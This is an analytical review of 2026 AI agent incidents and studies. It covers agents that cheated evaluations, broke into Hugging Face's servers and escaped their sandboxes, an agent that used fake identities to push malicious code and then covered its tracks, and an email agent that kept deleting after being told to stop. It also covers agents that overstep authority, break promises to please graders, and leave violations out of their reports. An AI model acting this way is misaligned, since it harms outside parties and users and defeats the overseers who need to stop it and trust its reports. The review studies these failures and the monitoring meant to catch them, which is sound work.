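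The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of the internal model's training. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's claim that training made such behaviour more common.

### An experiment on what training does

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related problems, worked with OpenAI to study the effect of training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

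They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. If the model follows the grader, its behaviour changes with the grader's supposed preference. The measure is

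gap = logit *R*(grader for, developer against) − logit *R*(grader against, developer for)

where *R* is how often the model shows the behaviour and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

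An earlier attempt failed because the documents described only one party's wishes, and models assumed that the other parties agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. When the documents included conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified which party each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

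The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and the developer, the results changed comparatively little.

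For a test with more at stake, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The figures show how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

"Told" means told through the documents. The last column shows the odds of breaking the promise in one condition divided by the odds in the other. Changing the model's belief about the grader doubled those odds early in training and multiplied them by nearly seventy later.

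Unlike the July incident, this experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself in the same situation, and the model often stated its choice explicitly in its chain of thought. It is the best evidence here that training for task success can make a model more willing to break a commitment. But when the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier version. Training had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, whether that favored keeping the promise or breaking it. It is therefore too simple to say that training makes models more willing to cross limits in general. Training with better graders could use the same responsiveness to make agents more careful, which may be part of why Claude Mythos Preview took fewer destructive actions than its predecessors in Anthropic's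 tests. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that behaves well because it expects a grader's approval may behave differently when the grader is flawed or absent.

The late version might also have learned the documents better, which would widen the gap even if its goals hadn't changed. The much flatter results for users against the developer are evidence against this explanation. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and versions of o3 without safety training may differ a lot from the o3 that OpenAI released. Breaking a promise in a coding exercise is also very different from attacking a company.

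Another experiment in the same study links reward-seeking to cheating. It compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference moved the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. Learning to cheat seems to make a model more sensitive to graders even in tasks that offer no way to cheat.

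Chains of thought may not reveal the change. In a separate set of tests, the early and late versions of o3 both wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting such remarks alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

### An agent that did not have to escape

A case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is simpler in one respect, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July. AISI counted 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

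In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

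Open internet access explains how the agent could reach these people but not why it tried to deceive them. According to AISI, the agent turned to deception while persisting at a hard task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the errors do not fully explain the behavior.

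It is less certain whether the limits were plain to the agent. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, since it thought models with safety training did not need the instruction. The agent tried to cover its tracks, which suggests it had recognised that people would object. However, AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the whole scenario was fictional. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for a character in an exercise has misread its situation, even if its behaviour looks deceptive. Anthropic plans to examine these transcripts too.

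In its system card for Mythos 5, published the month before, Anthropic concluded that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for the sake of a user's goal, and is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Anthropic looked for evidence of this awareness in the model's internal activity, using probes, which are small classifiers that detect particular patterns in that activity, and a tool that translates it into short descriptions. An investigating model then compared the results with what Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning.

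This finding makes it harder to explain all reckless actions as misunderstandings. If the model represents an action as forbidden and still takes it, repeating the rule may not help. But Anthropic warns that the translated descriptions are not reliable accounts of what the model is thinking. A model that represents an action as forbidden could also still misjudge other facts, for example by badly underestimating the damage or taking the whole situation for a test.

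The same card reports a test in which Claude models came across leaked answers to their tasks. When the system prompt described using leaked information as cheating, all the models became less likely to mention in their final report that they had used it. Stating a limit more plainly can therefore make an agent less open about crossing it.

### Whether willingness has risen

Frequent rule-breaking does not by itself show that agents break rules more often than they used to. The Hugging Face attack took place under conditions that would encourage rule-breaking in any model. One was the difficulty of the tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed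 on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An impossible task does not excuse the attack, because an agent can always report that it is stuck. But the July figures describe how agents behave when honest work cannot succeed, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's test of office-style computer tasks is better evidence of change because it put several models in the same impossible situation. For example, Anthropic asked them to forward an email that did not exist. Some wrote the email themselves and sent it, when they should have said it was missing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did this kind of thing slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, whether the system prompt encouraged or discouraged it. This is a real but small rise under equal conditions, and less was at stake than in an attack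 on a company.

OpenAI had also removed most of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do at their best. In later preliminary experiments, it found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. So a model's willingness to cross limits can change with its setup. It also seems unlikely that the agents simply lacked information, since many had already written that the attack was out of scope. That system prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, so it may work by making them give more weight to a limit they already know.

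Greater persistence alone can make agents break rules more often. Suppose an agent with an impossible task has a 1% chance of trying something forbidden in each hour of work. Over 10 hours the chance is about 10%, and over 100 hours it is about 63%. A newer agent that works ten times as long will break rules much more often per task, even if it is no more likely to do so in any given hour. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the message board. The increase it saw during training could have a similar cause if later versions worked longer on each task or had become better at thinking of ways around an obstacle.

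The July numbers are also hard to turn into rates. The roughly 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the others probably never found the board. Of the agents that did find it, 90% joined the attack, but they had usually found it because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Their decisions also weren't independent, because they could see hundreds of others taking part. The internal model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, but we can't tell whether it was more willing than GPT-5.6 Sol to cross limits without knowing how many agents ran on each.

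AISI's runs allow a fairer comparison because seven models faced the same challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 crossed a limit in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. But most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent observations. The misconfigured prompts may also have affected some models more than others.

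The Hugging Face attack also rested on the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts. If someone had corrected them on July 9, they could have submitted the flags they had worked out and would have had little reason to attack anyone. The correction would probably have stopped the harm, which is the mark of a judgment failure. But the mistake was about how to cheat successfully, and it didn't make the attack look permitted. A corrected agent would still have cheated on its task. The mistake explains why the agents thought breaking into another company's servers would be useful, but not why they were willing to do it.

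To test whether that willingness is new, someone would have to give an older model the same tasks, budget and prompt, and a message board already full of invitations to join an attack, then count how many agents accept. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 did something similar for ordinary coding. Only OpenAI could run such a test for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and it has moved that model's weights into restricted storage.

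## The view that agents judge their situation badly

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but in many other incidents nothing suggests that the agent knowingly crossed a limit. It misreads what it is allowed to do, loses track of an instruction or misses a consequence that a sensible person would see, and then does the damage as if it were ordinary work. On this view, *m*, the chance that the agent misreads its situation, accounts for most of the harm. The harmful action can be easy to carry out, and the agent need not be more willing than earlier agents to break a rule it is aware of.

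### The OpenClaw deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the agent started deleting emails.

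Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and a comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

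Yue blamed compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows this window, the software around the model replaces older messages with a summary. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out her instruction to wait. Deleting email takes no new ability. If Yue is right, the agent still had the task but no longer had the instruction, so the deletions don't show that it was willing to disobey her.

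Some details fit this account less well. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The answer is weak evidence, because her question had just restated the rule. Beforehand, Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, though she said she might have missed one.

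The stop messages are a bigger problem for this view. A judgment failure should end when someone corrects the misreading, and three orders to stop did not end this one. The agent may not have received them in time. OpenClaw's documentation describes a default setting that passes new messages to a running agent at its next model call, and other settings that hold them until the run ends. But it describes the software as of September 2026, and the February version may have worked differently. If the agent read the messages and carried on, the lost instruction cannot explain the later deletions.

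### What happens when a limit drops out of view

Experiments support the mechanism Yue described. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave each of seven models a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the model received a request that it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in view. After a single compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

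Chen then had three AI judges check 81 of the summaries. Models broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary had left it out and in none where the summary had kept it. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary local rules like Yue's by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not leaking secrets, by only 6.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V4 also did worse after compaction (59%) than when it had never received a rule (37%). Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the reason not to do it.

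*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running the what-if test for a judgment failure. The researchers tested five models on ten kinds of operational work, such as rolling back production software, and removed the limits from the summary. The agents crossed a limit in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0%. The forbidden action was still available, so the agents had the same ability and opportunity in both conditions.

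In a separate set of six domains, including mailbox sorting, agents crossed a limit in 9% of runs when it was fully visible to them and in 55% when it was missing. Even in these domains, then, missing information does not explain every violation.

Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their rates don't measure how often agents lose instructions in practice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives some evidence on this from 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. About 81% of the constraints remained after compaction. Instructions about how to work and what not to do were about six times as likely to be lost as descriptions of what to build.

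### Misreading what the user allowed

An agent can also have the full instruction and still misjudge what it permits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority. The researchers, mainly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 simulated tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare. For each task they specified the user's request, what would complete it and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

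The experiment covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Ordinary pressure | Malicious text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
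| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

The last two columns are the study's only breakdown by cause, and they come from 87 matched pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task contained planted text meant to mislead the agent, and the other applied ordinary pressure. Zhang and colleagues list 14 triggers but give no rate for each. Five come from the user's instructions, such as a vague scope, a phrase with two meanings or an old instruction that no longer applies. Nine come from the surroundings, including a tempting item next to the task, outdated documentation and the two malicious triggers. Most of the triggers invite a misreading. An exception is a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, which tests the agent's willingness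 to break a rule at least as much as its judgment.

Zhang and colleagues made sure that nothing the agent could see spelled out the limit, so it had to infer the limit from the request or ask. The 19.2% therefore doesn't measure how often agents knowingly disobey. It also isn't a rate for everyday use, because the tasks imitate situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The limits can also be debatable. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went too far, but the AI judge did not.

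Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This fits the idea that agents that overstepped were missing information, but cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked only after the first overstep.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, also suggests that agents act too early. In more than 99% of runs, the agent looked something up before acting, but often not the information that would have settled whether the action was allowed. When agents in the four strongest setups had enough evidence before acting, they decided correctly in 97% to 100% of the cases where the action was unauthorised. The agents chose how much to check, so this result does not prove that more checking would have prevented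 the other violations.

### Agents that had read the rule

Other tests are harder to reconcile with this view. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's sign-off. The user had left, and the software prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. The agent had seen the rule before almost all the violations, and it had written the rule down in most of the runs that judges examined.

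In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranging care on behalf of patients read the guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs. They still acted without a required permission in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of runs where they had not read it.

Misjudgment could still be part of the explanation. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke the same rules more often when they appeared in company documents than when the user stated them. The agents may have wrongly concluded that the user's request outranked the documents. Their final reports often left out the violation, which could mean they were hiding it or saw nothing wrong. Research on human error separates slips and mistakes from deliberate violations, and these records do not show which occurred. Biased reasoning, which Anthropic has reported in Claude Mythos 5, falls between mistakes and deliberate violations because the model reads the evidence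 selectively, in ways that justify continuing.

### Project Vend

Agents can also know what they are allowed to do and still miss an obvious consequence. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

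An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. An agent can therefore accept a correction in conversation and later revert, which matters to anyone who uses correction to test for a judgment failure.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

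The newer models were still naive. Both agents were ready to fix a price months ahead for a large onion purchase, but cancelled when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and backed off when someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. Both incidents are clear judgment failures by the what-if test, although some of the staff were trying to get the agents to make mistakes.

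Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes happened because training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the bad judgment comes from what the models are inclined to do, and better information alone might not fix it.

### What scattered failures show

Rerunning an agent many times from the same point shows whether it fails consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical formula to split a model's error into two parts:

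error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. Variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose an agent deletes a database in three of ten reruns. If a deletion scores 1 and a harmless run, the correct result, scores 0, the average score is 0.3. Bias² is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so variance makes up 70% of the total error of 0.30. If the agent deletes the database in nine of ten reruns, bias² is 0.81 and variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 10% of the total error.

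With a yes-or-no outcome like this, the scattered share is always one minus the failure rate, so it adds no information. It is more useful when an agent can fail in several ways. Suppose two agents each behave correctly in four runs out of ten. The first deletes the same directory in all six of its failures, while the second deletes one directory in three failures and a different one in the other three. If each directory counts as a separate outcome, the scattered share is 40% for the first agent and 55% for the second.

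Hägele and colleagues measured which answers models gave to multiple-choice questions and which tests their code passed, usually with at least 30 samples per question. They used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied between attempts. Even on the same question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones but were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and varied more on the hardest, though the second result was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

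Critics dispute how much follows from this. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is true. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure of incoherence combines at least three problems that have different causes and fixes.

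When an agent's failures are scattered, that is evidence that the model isn't pursuing a harmful aim at every opportunity, but it is not evidence of bad judgment. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule three times in ten also produces scattered failures, and bad judgment can produce consistent failures if the agent misreads its situation in the same way every time. Ying and colleagues found an example of consistent misreading in the production-rollback task, where agents crossed a limit in all 25 runs when the limits were removed and in none when they were restored.

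Oversteps in the authority study also tended to recur when a task was repeated in the same setup. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each of their 24 setups, and 24.3% of the task-and-setup pairs had at least one overstep. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% risk, about 47% of the pairs would have had at least one. Agents seem to misjudge some tasks repeatedly and most tasks rarely.

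### Three meanings of "degraded"

People who say that an agent's judgment has degraded may mean that it was always weak, that it gets worse during a long task, or that it is worse than an earlier model's. These claims need different evidence.

Plenty of evidence suggests that agents' judgment was always weak. Project Vend shows this in older models, and the authority study shows it in much newer ones on tasks limited to five minutes. "Degraded" is the wrong word because their judgment hasn't declined, though it can seem to when an agent moves to harder work. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, which apparently never triggered the compaction that later exposed the weakness.

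Judgment can also get worse within a session, and lost instructions are the best-documented way this happens. Compaction may not be the only cause. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as a conversation grows, agents obey prohibitions less but keep following instructions to do something. Chen did not see this effect in GLM-5.1, which never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed session, but that session was only about 5,900 tokens long.

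The evidence for a steady decline is weaker. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes simulated vending-machine businesses in which every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to how full the context window was. In *BABA-Bench*, the median first permission violation came 42% of the way through a run, and 35% of the runs had one in the first third. A constant risk throughout the run would produce roughly the same pattern. In the coding tests of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing rules in compaction cannot explain why they started.

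The claim that newer models judge worse than older ones has the least support here. Project Vend suggests the opposite, although Anthropic changed the tools and instructions along with the model. OpenAI did find more serious misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, but its comparison doesn't separate misreading a situation from being willing to misbehave. A better test would give both models the same sessions twice, once with a crucial fact or limit missing and once with it restored. If the newer model did more harm only when the information was missing, poor judgment would be the more likely cause. If it also did more harm when it had the information, the newer model would be more willing to cause harm as well.

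## The view that the deployment failed, not the agent

Ability, willingness and judgment are all properties of the agent. Some policy researchers and security professionals think investigators should start instead with the people who gave the agent its access, set its limits and decided whether to stop it. If those people did their jobs badly, the kind of failure that occurred in the agent matters much less, and a long argument about it may help the company that ran the agent.

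### What "rogue" and "misaligned" leave out

The attack on Hugging Face led to inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn these investigators against words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". If investigators ask why a model behaved as it did, the company can present the incident as novel and impossible to anticipate, and liability as an unsolved problem. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to ask what managers knew and decided, and to look for "AI model hazards", their term for conventional safeguard failures for which regulators can hold a company accountable.

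The main evidence offered for this view is a 64-day timeline compiled from OpenAI's own disclosures. On May 26 an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged port scanning inside the research environment, and staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5 another alert showed that the agents' package store had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI partly fixed the problem and restarted the evaluation on July 7, three days before the attack began. It confirmed on July 20 that its models were responsible, but did not shut down the research models until July 23. On July 29 it found one saved version still running.

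These dates make it hard to argue that the escape was sudden and that nobody could have foreseen it. However, the timeline overstates the June warning by listing the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under June 27. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research counted those in July, after the restart.

Calling an incident a judgment failure is no more neutral than calling it misalignment, because either label can shift attention away from the company. According to *The Agents Didn’t Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, OpenAI first stressed the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" involved in the attack and only later called it misaligned behaviour. Google avoided the word. In September it disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three outside systems by guessing logins or reusing credentials from a public repository, and its security vice-president said the model thought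 the systems were part of the test. The two companies have therefore given three explanations that can each serve as an excuse: the ability was unprecedented, the model misbehaved, or it made an honest mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a model's outputs reflect only human processes and decisions, not intent, knowledge or agency in the model. Their case for accountability doesn't depend on this claim. The labels can still be useful if the claim is true, because "willingness" and "judgment" can describe behaviour without implying intent.

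Evidence that an agent was willing to break in can even strengthen the case against a company, because a company that knows its agents may do this has less excuse for weak safeguards. OpenAI's records show that training rewarded agents for breaking into places they were not supposed to enter. But OpenAI searched those records only after the attack, so investigators would still have to establish what it knew beforehand.

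### Delegated discretion

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also rejects the idea that the agents "went rogue", but he pays more attention to why agents do things nobody planned. He draws on *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people oversee agents, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it the freedom to decide how to pursue that goal, which Passi and Singh call "delegated discretion".

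This freedom is much of the reason to use an agent, since a person who had to specify every step could write an ordinary program. Singh concludes that builders and deployers remain responsible for keeping an agent within its limits even when they did not anticipate the steps it took. His standard is stricter than one based on ignored warnings, because it would apply even if there had been no warnings before the July attack.

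Singh also writes that the warning signs appeared in different places. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour, a security system could detect suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure operator could see a service misbehaving. Security responders had identified the message board weeks before the attack, but the people who led the later response, after agents had disrupted the package store, did not know it existed. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access. The evaluations then resumed, and the agents set up a new board.

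In the timeline by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI appears as a single decision-maker that repeatedly overrode warnings. Singh describes an organisation in which nobody had connected the warnings. OpenAI is responsible either way, but giving someone the power to stop an evaluation would not have helped much if that person had never heard of the message board. Singh therefore wants a safety team with the authority to refuse any restart after reviewing findings from both research and security staff. He compares the danger of routine restarts to that of the repeated decisions to accept known problems before the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

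OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop and restart evaluations. According to Singh, it also reports that, based on retrospective tests, the monitor it now runs on chains of thought would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in. This monitoring was not running during the July evaluations, which supports the view that the deployment failed. But the monitor relies on what agents write about their plans, which is the kind of evidence that an inquiry into management alone would neglect.

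### Whether the laboratories skipped the basics

In October 2026 the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen cybersecurity professionals about the year's breakouts. As Hermes summarises the article, they blamed laboratories for neglecting containment practices that have been standard since the 1990s. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, attributed the Hugging Face attack to badly configured containment, not to very clever agents. Dan Wallach of RAND pointed out that the break-in went unnoticed for days. He contrasted this with the French company Mistral, which noticed its Large 4 model trying to operate outside its test environment and cut it off.

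Security professionals had made similar complaints at the Black Hat conference in August. They were less surprised by the breakouts than by the laboratories' inability to see them in real time, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, gives details that support the charge. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that OpenAI rebuilt the crashed package store in early July without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. By July 19 agents had administrator rights on a research cluster and were reading cloud secrets. However, the agents had first reached the internet through a chain of zero-days in the one service that connected them to the outside. Routine patching could not have prevented this, because the software's maker didn't yet know about the flaws. Cutting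 off that service's internet connection or monitoring it more closely would have worked. The charge is therefore fair for isolation, monitoring and the late patch, but basic security has to meet a higher standard when an agent can find zero-days.

The agents in AISI's hacking challenge had internet access by design, so they had no barrier to break. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between what the agents could do and what they had authority to do. To fix this, AISI would have had to restrict which sites the agents could use and what they could do there, rather than build stronger barriers. Such restrictions are harder to set when an agent needs the internet for its work.

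### CSET's study of AI harm

The claim that deployment matters more than the model also has some support from a wider set of incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six mechanisms by which AI use leads to harm. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 cases that CSET had chosen non-randomly from the AI Incident Database, then checked them by sorting a random set of 200 incidents from the same database.

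| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without consent |
| Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes the system behave harmfully | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
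| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | A faulty algorithm that cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule bad output | Wrongly cancelled British visas |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in an unsuitable setting | Shopping searches that promoted vaccine misinformation |

In the visa case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company invalidated a result, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government began deporting people. Anyone who looked at the total should have known that something had gone wrong in the software.

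Hoffmann also finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability. She bases this on the many incidents that involved single-purpose systems. Those incidents are good evidence that weak systems can do serious harm, but much weaker evidence about how risk changes as models improve. Simple systems have been used for longer and in more places, so they could cause many incidents even if each use carried little risk. The database also relies on news reports, which favour cases that attract attention.

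The study also predates the break-ins of 2026. CSET published it in October 2025, and Hoffmann's examples include recidivism scores, facial recognition, driver assistance, search rankings and chatbots. A crude risk score can do great harm if a judge relies on it, but breaking into a company's servers takes skill. So the weak correlation doesn't rule out a capability gain in a particular agent incident.

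Hoffmann designed the categories partly to show which people should act, and they don't separate the three explanations. An agent that misreads a code freeze and one that ignores it could both count as AI failures. Evidence can also be hidden when the focus is on people instead of models. Hoffmann notes that telling negligence from intent can require knowledge of a company's internal decisions, which outsiders rarely have. She assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

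### Different models in the same open environment

Claude models behaved differently from one another in Anthropic's own hacking tests, which suggests that an open environment does not fully explain an incident. If it did, any sufficiently able agent placed in it should behave in much the same way. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the models had internet access although they were told in their prompt that they had none. The newsletter article *When AI Agents Reach Real-World Systems* reports that one model continued its attack after finding evidence that it had reached a real system. Another convinced itself that the real systems were part of the simulation. A newer research model stopped by itself once it concluded that the system was real.

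In all these cases, someone had left the network open, but the outcome also depended on what the model did next. The comparison between models is rough, since there were only a few runs and the different organisations targeted may have given the models different clues. AISI's runs are better evidence, because the models faced the same challenge and Claude Mythos 5 crossed a limit far more often than the others.

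Another reason to study the agent is that protections sometimes fail. Suppose a laboratory mistakenly leaves the network open in one run out of 1,000. An agent that attacks an outside system in a fifth of those runs will cause an attack once in 5,000 runs overall, while one that attacks in a hundredth of them will cause an attack once in 100,000. The laboratory is equally careless in both cases, but the second agent causes one-twentieth as many attacks.

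This calculation treats the opening as an accident unrelated to the agent. In OpenAI's case, the agents helped create it. Green writes that they had been probing for a way onto the internet since about April. If a persistent agent finds an opening in one run out of 50 and attacks in a fifth of those, it attacks in one run out of 250. An agent's inclinations can therefore affect how often its containment fails as well as what it does afterwards.

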